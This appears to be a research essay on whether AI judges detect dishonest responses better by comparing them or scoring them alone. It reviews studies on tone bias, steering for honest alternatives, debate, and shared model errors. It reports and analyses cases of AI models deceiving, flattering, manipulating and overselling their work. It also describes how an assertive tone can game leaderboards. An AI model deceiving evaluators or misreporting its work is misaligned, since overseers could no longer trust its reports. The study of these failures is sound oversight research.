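A judge that cannot tell which of two responses is better may choose the one that sounds better. In several experiments, AI judges made this mistake more often when comparing responses side by side than when scoring each one alone. The risk is greatest when the responses clearly differ in tone or polish but the difference in substance is hard to see. Comparison can instead reduce the risk when it makes the substance easier to see. The experiments measured factual accuracy, instruction following and answer quality, and none tested dishonesty.

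### Confident answers look more accurate

Researchers knew that a confident tone misleads people before they asked whether the evaluation format makes this worse. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Online workers marked whether each answer contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

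The workers underestimated the number of errors overall, especially when the answers were assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers in the models' usual tone, but the workers thought the cautious ones contained more. Assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality (the correlation was 0.68), although this may be because better answers tend to sound more confident.

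The workers saw two answers at a time but rated each one separately, so the study does not compare the two formats. But its results show that a confident tone can affect absolute ratings too.

### Changing the tone and keeping the content

Tripathi and colleagues used four AI judges to test whether the evaluation format matters. They took 400 requests with formatting rules and had GPT-4 write a response to each that followed every rule. GPT-4 then rewrote each response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The flattering version of an answer about Arctic weather, for example, opens with "What an excellent observation". Both versions followed all the rules, so a judge asked only about formatting should have called a tie.

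For a second test they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, with answers from six models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the same three styles, and asked the judge again. They told the rewriting model to change only the tone and leave any mistakes uncorrected. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles, and the share of ties in the first test.

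| Judge | Switched when scoring | Switched when comparing | Ties when scoring | Ties when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts in about 35% of cases when comparing responses side by side and 9% when scoring them individually. Assertiveness, wordiness and flattery had almost the same effect, and larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. Averaging over both presentation orders does not correct for a preference for a particular tone.

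Some of the 35% may have little to do with tone, because any rewrite of the losing answer would probably have changed the verdict on some close pairs. The researchers do not describe a control in which the model rewrote that answer in a neutral style.

A third test used pairs of responses in which the worse one sounded more confident. GPT-4 wrote responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, then made them more assertive. One request was for a camera advertisement with a few words in capitals. GPT-4 wrote a version without the capitals, then made it more assertive by calling the camera "groundbreaking" and its photos "breathtaking". Before these changes, the two larger judges generally recognised the better response, whether they were comparing or scoring. Once the worse response sounded assertive, they became much less accurate when comparing, especially if it broke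 only one or two rules. Their accuracy when scoring hardly changed.

The researchers then tried to move models up a leaderboard by changing only the tone of their answers. They ranked the six MT-Bench models with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which wins raise a player's score and losses lower it. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six again. When the judge compared answers directly, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably. The changes were smaller when the researchers derived wins and losses from scores given to each answer separately. A developer could use an assertive tone deliberately to raise a model's ranking, and a model trained on such comparisons could also learn to do so.

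### Stable scores may be insensitive

A low rate of switching is a good sign only if the scores also track quality, since a judge that gave every response a 6 would never switch but would be useless. The test with worse but assertive responses is therefore the best evidence for scoring, because judges still scored the better response higher.

Other results are less reassuring. The judges gave both responses identical scores in 85% to 93% of the equally good pairs. Weighted averages rarely tie, so Tripathi and colleagues probably compared whole-number scores, which can hide small changes. Scoring also produced the more stable leaderboard, but that ranking may have been less accurate, since it placed GPT-4 in the bottom three of six models even though GPT-4 was probably the strongest.

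Tests of AI speech judges show more directly how a score can hide a bias. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues raised the volume of recordings by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the quiet and loud versions identical scores but preferred the loud version when it compared them. All five judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder one, though only slightly, choosing it 58% of the time on average with ties counted as half. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a recording, another judge, UniSRM, barely changed its score but chose the longer version in only 7% of comparisons. Huo and colleagues conclude that comparison reveals small differences that scores hide, but can also let an irrelevant difference decide the result.

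The weighted averages that help to break ties could likewise pick up a small preference for confident answers.

Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on instruction following, and they say future work should test other criteria, such as factual accuracy, and more kinds of model. They did not use GPT models as judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the responses. Their four judges are open models from 2024, far weaker than today's best.

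Their results are also hard to apply to honesty because tone can affect how honest an answer is. One MT-Bench question asks how many people boarded a bus. The original answer wrongly gives 15 instead of 38, and the assertive version calls 15 "indisputable". That word is a distractor for an evaluator judging which answer follows instructions better, but an evaluator judging which is more honest could reasonably count the unjustified certainty against it. Comparison might then help by making the added certainty easier to notice, but the judges in the experiment were not asked about honesty.

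### When the worse answer looks better

Comparison can work better than absolute rating for ordinary responses but worse for responses designed to mislead. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on both kinds. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, and the misleading ones came from LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human labels.

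| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when comparing and better on misleading pairs when scoring. (The table omits a fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, because Jeong and colleagues report conflicting figures for it.) Ties between printed scores explain part of comparison's advantage on ordinary pairs. On a separate set of 358 ordinary pairs, the researchers used weighted averages instead of printed scores, and comparison still led by 4 to 12 percentage points.

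When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared misleading pairs, it did worse than guessing, so the surface appeal of the wrong answer was misleading it. The difference between the formats was much smaller for stronger judges. For GPT-4o it was about 2 percentage points, or six of the 319 pairs, which could easily be chance. A capable judge may therefore not be misled by these particular wrong answers in either format, though a more capable model might write more convincing ones.

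### Assess separately, then compare

The judges often noticed a response's weaknesses but gave them too little weight and chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 incorrect comparisons and found that 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the response the judge had picked.

PREPAIR, a proposed remedy, has the judge write an assessment of each response in a separate prompt, without seeing the other. The judge then sees both responses with their assessments and picks one. In one case, the task was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response listed many uses of AI, and the other described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it pointed out that the task called for only one example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

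Across six judges, PREPAIR raised average accuracy on misleading pairs from 59.5% to 70.6%, or 11 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 24.48% is the average relative gain, which looks large because the weakest judges started low. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 18 points and GPT-4o by only 0.3.

Most of the benefit seems to come from showing judges each response separately. When the judges wrote separate assessments but could see both responses, accuracy rose by only 3 points on average. Asking them to explain their reasoning before an ordinary comparison lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

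PREPAIR lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It also needs an extra call to the judge for each response, although developers can reuse an assessment in later comparisons. On misleading pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were still slightly more accurate with plain scoring than with PREPAIR.

### Why comparing changes what people weigh

Psychologists call the two formats joint and separate evaluation, and they have found many cases in which people's preferences reverse when the format changes. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a study with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, while people who saw both offered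 more for the larger one.

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some qualities are hard to judge without a reference point. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is easy to recognise as a defect. Seeing both dictionaries lets people compare their numbers of entries, so this quality has more influence on the choice.

An experiment with CD players supports this explanation. One player had less sound distortion and the other held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered less for the clearer one than for the one that held more discs (an average of $212 against $256), while students who saw both offered more for the clearer one ($228 against $204). The researchers then told other students the best and worst distortion levels on the market. With this information, even students who saw only one player offered more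 for the clearer one ($222 against $177), just as those who saw both had done. Examples of very honest and very dishonest reports might similarly help people who rate honesty one response at a time.

In the missing-file example, the hypothesis predicts that comparison will help, because response B makes A's omission easy to see. Hsee and colleagues cite a similar idea from the education researcher Herbert Marsh. In several studies, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who taught them little than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh predicted that students who compared the lectures would pay more attention to content.

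That prediction seems to conflict with Jeong and colleagues' view that comparison draws attention to superficial features, but both can be right because the effect of comparison depends on which differences it makes easier to see. If neither response contains anything that exposes the dishonesty, comparison mainly highlights length, detail and tone. Lawyers' preference for longer answers in Yang and colleagues' study may be an example.

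Comparison can also reduce the influence of a fault that is obvious from one response alone. In another study that Hsee and colleagues describe, people judged two candidates for the US Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a minor crime, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who rated the candidates separately favoured the one with the clean record, but people who saw both voted for the one with the conviction. An evaluator might similarly excuse a visible exaggeration in the more useful of two reports, especially if asked which report is better.

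The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that such reversals leave open whether either kind of evaluation is reliable. A post of the same name on the blog Conversable Economist (2018) quotes his account of how sellers can exploit both. When customers see only one product, the seller can display strengths that are easy to judge and describe weaknesses in terms that customers cannot interpret. When customers see two products together, the seller can draw attention to an easy comparison that seems important, whether or not it is. A model could use similar tactics in a report on its work to get a good evaluation.

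### How a change in weights changes the verdict

Suppose an honest response leads a dishonest one by 1 unit on honesty but trails by 1.5 units on polish. With the same noise as in the earlier signal detection examples, the difference between the evaluator's two impressions has a standard deviation of √2. If h is the weight the evaluator gives to honesty and w is the weight they give to polish, then

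P(picks the honest response) = Φ((h × 1 − w × 1.5) / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. When h is 1 and w is 0.2, the evaluator picks the honest response 69% of the time. If w rises to 0.8, this falls to 44%, even though the evaluator perceives the difference in honesty just as well.

A comparison might raise both weights. An evaluator who notices little about honesty when reading responses alone might have h at 0.3 and w at 0.2. Scoring the responses separately, this evaluator would put the honest one ahead only 50% of the time. Comparing them side by side would increase that to 61% if it raised h to 1 and w to 0.4, but reduce it to 39% if it raised h only to 0.5 and w to 0.6. These weights are invented, but they show why neither format can be better in every case.

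Polish also matters less when the two responses are equally polished, because a feature they share largely cancels out. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), AI judges' scores shifted substantially with the language of a response, but the judges ranked pairs of responses about equally well in each language. Comparison can even be harder to manipulate than scoring. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites work in which stock phrases designed to win over a judge affected comparisons less than scores.

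## Which alternative should a response be compared with?

A second response helps an evaluator most when it reveals what the first one hides. In the missing-file example, response B does this well, but only someone who knew about the missing file could have written it. A developer needs a response to compare against when nobody yet knows what is wrong. It could come from the model under suspicion, a human expert, other models or an opponent who argues against the original response. Only the use of responses from the model under suspicion has been tested directly on dishonesty. Most evidence on the other sources concerns correctness or general quality.

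### Getting an honest answer from the same model

In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) have the model suspected of dishonesty write the alternative response itself. They make the model more honest by adding a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to its internal activity while it writes.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, and the next layer uses these to compute its own. Steering adds a fixed list of the same length, v, to the activations h at one layer:

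h′ = h + v

The later layers then use h′ instead of h, which changes the probability of each possible next word. The user's request and the model's permanent settings stay the same.

The researchers train v on a single example. They adjust it in small steps so that the model becomes more likely to write an honest answer and less likely to write a dishonest one, then use the same vector on new prompts. Steering works best in the middle layers, where the model's activations begin to differ between honest and dishonest prompts.

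To check a response, the researchers have the model answer the same prompt again with the vector switched on. An AI judge reads both answers and scores the original. This combines the two formats, because the judge gives an absolute rating but has another answer to compare with. Every response still gets a score, so the researchers can measure performance by AUROC.

The method suits the definition of dishonesty used here, because a steered answer can only draw on information the model already has. If the coding agent's log records a failed search, steering might get the agent to mention it. If the agent had copied the wrong rates by mistake, the steered report would probably repeat them, and the judge would see no contrast.

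### Gains and reversals

The researchers tested the method on manipulation and flattery. They started with 13 categories of manipulation and kept nine, and they used feedback on 300 poems to study flattery. They prompted the models to produce the dishonest responses.

The people who checked the data had low agreement about individual responses, with an alpha of 0.23. People can agree that one group of responses is more manipulative on average and still disagree about many of the responses in it, so the labels are weak evidence that a judge got a particular case wrong.

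On manipulation, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.893 when it saw each response alone to 0.946 when it also saw the steered alternative. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.859 to 0.929. The share of dishonest-honest pairs that each judge put in the wrong order therefore fell by about half, from 10.7% to 5.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 14.1% to 7.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

But the same alternatives made the weakest judge worse at detecting manipulation. It may have struggled to use two long answers at once, as the smaller judges in Wang and colleagues' experiments seemed to. Strong judges also got worse at detecting obvious flattery. They could already recognise it in a single response, so the alternative added little and could still mislead them. For example, sincere praise for a good poem might look like flattery beside a less enthusiastic response.

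Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that an alternative helps most when the task is difficult but still within the judge's ability. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether a new task falls in that range, and using the method outside it can do harm. It would be sensible to test the method first on some responses with known labels.

The researchers also split the cases into hard and easy, based on how well the judge had done on them without help. Part of the improvement on hard cases is regression to the mean. Some cases land in the hard group only because the judge happened to score them badly the first time, and those would improve on a second scoring anyway.

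Suppose a judge's dishonesty scores for dishonest responses average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the variance is noise that changes with each reading. The responses that score below 1 on the first reading average about 0.2. If the judge scores them again, still with no alternative to compare them with, they will average about 0.6, a gain of 0.4 due only to noise. The easier half, which scored above 1, will drop from about 1.8 to 1.4. To avoid this, researchers could sort the cases with one set of scores and measure the starting point with another. The overall AUROC figures don't have this problem because they include every case.

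### Is any second answer enough?

The most useful experiment in the paper changes only the comparator.

| What the judge saw beside the response | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.846 | 15.4% |
| Another random answer from the same model | 0.778 | 22.2% |
| An answer the model wrote when asked to be honest | 0.876 | 12.4% |
| A steered answer | 0.911 | 8.9% |

Comparing a response with a random second answer worked worse than using no second answer, so the benefit cannot come from comparison alone. A model that has just flattered a user will probably do so again when it answers the same prompt, which makes the original look normal.

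Asking the model to be honest achieved nearly half of the gain from steering. This is useful in practice because any user can ask a model for a more honest answer, while steering requires access to its internal activations, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial models.

The judge's prompt always put the alternative second and labeled it a "more honest alternative response". The judge therefore didn't have to work out which response was more honest, and part of the effect could come from the label. If random answers carried the same label, it was often false, which might explain why they made the results so much worse. A better test would describe both responses neutrally and vary their order.

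Steering may also change a text in ways unrelated to honesty, such as flattening its tone or altering its length. Tripathi and colleagues' judges often changed their verdicts when only the tone changed, so a judge comparing steered text could partly be reacting to style. Researchers could test this by steering with a random vector of the same size and checking whether the resulting alternatives still help.

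We also don't know how well the method would work on current models. The researchers studied small models, including Llama-3.1-8B in a repeat of the experiment, and told them to be dishonest. A vector that counteracts an instruction may be less effective against a habit learned in training. The judges were also older models. A current judge may detect the same manipulation so well from a single response that adding an alternative would make it less accurate, as happened with flattery.

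### A verified reference answer

If someone has already worked out the right answer, the judge can compare the response with it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect. AI judges then graded single answers or picked the correct one from a pair. They did this with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a person.

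The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level and 1 for perfect agreement. It separates questions GPT-4o had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Reference | Single answers, GPT-4o knew | Single answers, GPT-4o did not know | Pairs, GPT-4o knew | Pairs, GPT-4o did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
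| GPT-4o's own | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In both formats, the human reference made the biggest difference where GPT-4o did not know the answer. GPT-4o's own reference helped with pairs when it was right, but not when it was wrong. The drop from 0.28 to 0.14 could be chance, since both figures have wide margins of error. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same weakness in a similar method, where a judge that relies on its own wrong answer marks down correct responses.

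A model can write the reference, as long as a person checks it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, references that it wrote and people verified worked about as well as human ones (agreement was 0.61 against 0.69, a difference that could be chance). With no reference, agreement was 0.46. A reference that people had edited to contain an error lowered it to 0.21, while an irrelevant reference from another question did not cause such a drop. Plausible errors also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning reference answers supplied with MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

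Many honest reports can be acceptable, unlike answers to a mathematics problem. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much this matters. On questions with a single right answer, giving the judge a reference answer raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good ones it leaves alone. Part of that gain was almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

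On news summaries, the reference did harm. The judge had to flag sentences that did not match the original article.

| What the judge saw with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| A correct reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference | 0.618 | 70% |

Two good summaries can cover different facts, so the judge flagged true sentences just because the reference did not contain them. Adding the reference undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article, even though the judge could still check each sentence against it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one.

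A model report on a coding job could cause the same trouble. If it mentions a minor warning that another honest report leaves out, a judge may call the second report dishonest.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that telling the judge how to use a reference worked better than just putting one in the prompt. One of its prompts has the judge decide which output is more similar to the reference, which would be a risky way to check for honesty. The shortened version of response A, for example, matches the opening of response B word for word, so it would score very well on similarity despite leaving out the one fact that matters.

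Judges do not always accept a reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whichever reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. The problem nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed.

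Some resistance to false references is welcome, but the same tendency could lead a judge to dismiss a true reference that contradicts its own false belief. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of AI judges. Their results suggest that better models largely overcome it, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points in the main tests.

### Answers from several models

Without a trusted reference, a developer can collect answers from several models and hope that each draws attention to something different. *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such answers to help a judge choose between two responses, A and B. The judge first compares A with each extra answer, then B with each, and explains every verdict. A program keeps the explanations from comparisons that A or B lost, because these tend to contain more detail, and removes the verdicts.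 The judge reads these explanations before comparing A with B.

With GPT-4o as the judge, average accuracy on five tests of general quality rose from 73.6% to 80.3%. Part of the gain came from extra computation, since a majority vote over 16 ordinary judgments reached 76.7%. The largest improvement, from 68.5% to 85.0%, was on a test designed to expose judges' biases.

The extra answers did not have to be good. Some came from a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Random answers did harm in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, but the two methods use the extra text differently. Zhang and colleagues draw on a variety of models and give the judge specific criticisms of each response, and they don't tell the judge that the extra answers are better. The judge also has criticisms of both A and B, so any general harshness should largely cancel out. If someone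 used the same criticisms to flag a single report, the harshness would not cancel, and honest reports could look worse than they are.

None of the five tests measured honesty. Using several models might still help find omissions, because only one of them has to mention the missing file. But each would need access to the agent's log, since the request alone doesn't show that the search failed.

### An opposing argument

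A response can also be compared with a text that attacks it. In AI safety research, debate usually means two models arguing for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known science and technology. One copy defended the true statement and the other the false one. This is closer to deliberate deception than most of the evidence because one debater was told to argue for a falsehood. However, the judges had to identify the true statement, not the dishonest speaker.

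Human judges chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. Even the later figure is not far above the 50% they would have got by guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Persuasive arguments therefore seem to help judges only when an opponent argues against them.

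Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a position it thought was wrong, so this was a test of finding mistakes.

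Adding the critic improved the judge in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The judges mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

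Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming tasks. For the missing-file example, this suggests asking another capable model to look for one specific problem in response A and then having the judge check it. For instance, if the model objects that the rates in the table are last year's, the judge can open the table and check.

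Very weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreements together. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered it by about 3% for stronger ones. Cooperation is risky when one of the models is dishonest, because the two may settle on a false account.

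### When the comparator shares the falsehood

Any comparator is less useful if it contains the same falsehood as the response. Suppose the coding agent writes a second report in which it again claims that the tax update is done. A judge who compares the two reports will find no conflict over the rates and may take the agreement as confirmation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about consistency checks in general, since errors that models share produce no contradiction if they are consistent with one another.

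Taking the comparator from a different model only partly reduces this risk. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, about half of the seven models' answers to impossible requests were deceptive, so a comparator drawn from those answers would be deceptive about half the time. If the models were deceptive independently of one another, three such comparators would all be deceptive about one time in eight. The real figure is probably higher, since a request that gets a deceptive answer from one model is likely to get one from others.

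AI models' errors can overlap strongly, as research on AI judges shows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied three leading judges from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better response. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on 4.9% of items, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 62% of the time.

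An older analysis, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, which would favour choosing comparators from a different developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, the errors of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same company. Both papers found that accurate models can share many errors, so the best available model may not be an independent comparator.

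Agreement between models still carries some information. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to pick correct answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the candidate answers, this method beat a single AI judge on all seven benchmarks, but errors that the models share limit its accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors usually coincide. This makes the judge's confidence more realistic but does not uncover a falsehood that every model repeats.

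To find a falsehood that both answers share, the judge needs evidence from outside the answers. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked the typical cost of adding a storey to a house. The AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. If a second assistant had given the same cautious reply, the answer would have looked even more trustworthy. When the judge saw the passages, it found the price range and flagged the answer.

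## Can a comparison establish that a response is dishonest?

A comparison alone cannot establish that a response is dishonest, because the evaluator also needs a standard from outside the pair. If two coding agents both report that the tax update is done when neither found the new rates, an evaluator who has to choose will still call one report more honest. If both agents instead admit that the file is missing, the evaluator will still rank one as less honest.

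### The missing zero point

In the Bradley-Terry model, any amount c added to both scores cancels out:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−((v₁ + c) − (v₂ + c))) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁ − v₂))

Suppose that responses scoring above 0 are honest and those scoring below 0 are dishonest. Evaluators should prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time whether the two score 3 and 2 (both honest) or −2 and −3 (both dishonest). A thousand more comparisons would measure that percentage more precisely but would not show whether the responses were honest or dishonest.

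A comparison shows which of two items was judged better, but not whether either is good. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, describes this as a problem that all comparative methods share. Market researchers have it with best-worst scaling, where a customer who likes every product can give the same answers as one who dislikes them all, as Orme (2009) points out in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*.

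Both situations occur among the models in *SWE-DeceptionBench*. When Liu and colleagues put pressure on the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave deceptive answers to 95.8% of the impossible requests and Gemini-3.5-Flash to 96.7%, so both must have been deceptive on at least 92% of the requests. Without pressure, the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude-Opus-4.8 were 2.5% and 3.3%, so neither was deceptive on at least 94% of the requests. For either pair of models, a judge forced to choose would still pick one answer as more honest on every request.

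In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) showed human readers pairs of responses to the same prompt, both of which an AI judge had labelled deceptive. The readers said which response they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of pairs, they picked the one that the model had reported being more confident it could defend. The results show that readers can have clear preferences even when both responses are deceptive, although the question they answered was not about honesty.

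If 36 of 40 reports in a ranking have similar scores and the other four score far lower, those four may be dishonest and deserve a closer look. But the gap doesn't show how the groups differ. The 36 might be honest, or all 40 might fail to mention the missing file and the four might also invent test results.

### What a perfect judge would flag

The missing zero point matters most when dishonesty is rare. Suppose a developer draws 800 responses at random, puts them into 400 pairs, and has a perfect judge pick the less honest response in each. The judge picks the dishonest response whenever a pair contains one honest and one dishonest response, but it also has to pick one when both are honest or both are dishonest. The table gives the expected results for two base rates of dishonesty.

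| | 5% of responses dishonest | 50% of responses dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with two honest responses | 361 | 100 |
| Pairs with one of each | 38 | 200 |
| Pairs with two dishonest responses | 1 | 100 |
| Responses picked as less honest | 400 | 400 |
| Picked responses that are dishonest | 39 (9.75%) | 300 (75%) |
| Dishonest responses the judge does not pick | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

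If p is the base rate of dishonesty, the share of picks that are dishonest is 1 − (1 − p)², and the share of dishonest responses that the judge misses is p/2. At a 5% base rate, just over 90% of pairs contain no dishonest response, and the judge's pick from each of those pairs is a false accusation. At 50%, the judge misses a quarter of the dishonest responses because each was paired with another dishonest response and the judge could pick only one.

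Suppose a less able judge rates each response alone, catching 80% of dishonest responses and wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. At a 5% base rate, it flags 32 of the 40 dishonest responses and 38 of the 760 honest ones, so 46% of its flags are right. In a forced choice between one honest and one dishonest response, a judge with this sensitivity would be right about 96% of the time, less often than the perfect judge. Its flags are still far more likely to be right than the perfect judge's because it can leave a response unflagged.

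The perfect judge does catch more of the dishonest responses, 39 against 32, and a developer with time to investigate 400 responses might prefer that. But 400 is half of all the responses, which is a lot to investigate, and the comparisons provide no basis for choosing that cutoff or any other.

Real base rates can be much lower than 5%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research lab Transluce, used an AI judge to look for overselling, in which an agent makes its work seem more complete or better tested than it is. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. At a base rate of 1.8%, only 23% of the flags from the rating above and 3.6% of the perfect judge's picks would be right.

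### The closest match in a line-up

Police line-ups raise a similar problem. A witness usually sees one suspect among several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. If the suspect is also innocent, the witness should choose nobody. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Wells proposed that witnesses often make a relative judgment instead, choosing whoever looks most like the culprit.

Wells tested this in a 1993 paper, *What Do We Know About Eyewitness Identification?*, by taking the culprit out of a line-up. When witnesses to a staged crime saw six people including the culprit, 54% picked the culprit and 21% picked nobody. Other witnesses saw the same line-up without the culprit. If everyone who could recognise the culprit had noticed that the culprit was missing, about 75% would have picked nobody, but only 32% did. The share who picked one filler rose from 13% to 38%. This fits Wells's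 theory, although witnesses with a low standard for what counts as a match could have produced the same result without comparing the faces.

One proposed remedy was to show the faces one at a time and have the witness decide on each before seeing the next. Rod Lindsay and Wells found in 1985 that this reduced identifications of an innocent suspect from 43% to 17%, while correct identifications fell only from 58% to 50%. Many police forces adopted these sequential line-ups.

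Later researchers questioned whether witnesses were telling people apart better or had just become more reluctant to choose. In 2012 Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted used witnesses' confidence to draw ROC curves for both kinds of line-up. Showing all the faces together did at least as well as showing them one by one, and in some tests better. Wixted and Mickes later suggested that witnesses who see everyone at once notice which features all the faces share, and stop relying on them. In a similar way, shared noise cancels when an evaluator compares two answers to one prompt. Some researchers dispute the use of ROC curves here, and in 2014 a committee of the US National Research Council called the question unresolved.

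So comparing faces may help witnesses tell guilty people from innocent ones, but the risk of a false accusation can remain when everyone is innocent. Instructions strongly affect that risk. In a 1981 experiment by Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine, 78% of witnesses picked someone from a line-up without the culprit when the instructions implied that the culprit was there, compared with 33% when the instructions made it clear that the culprit might be absent. An evaluator comparing two AI reports could also be told that both may be honest. However, these experiments measured memory for faces, and an evaluator with an agent's log can check a claim against it, which a witness cannot do.

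### Ties, "both" and "neither"

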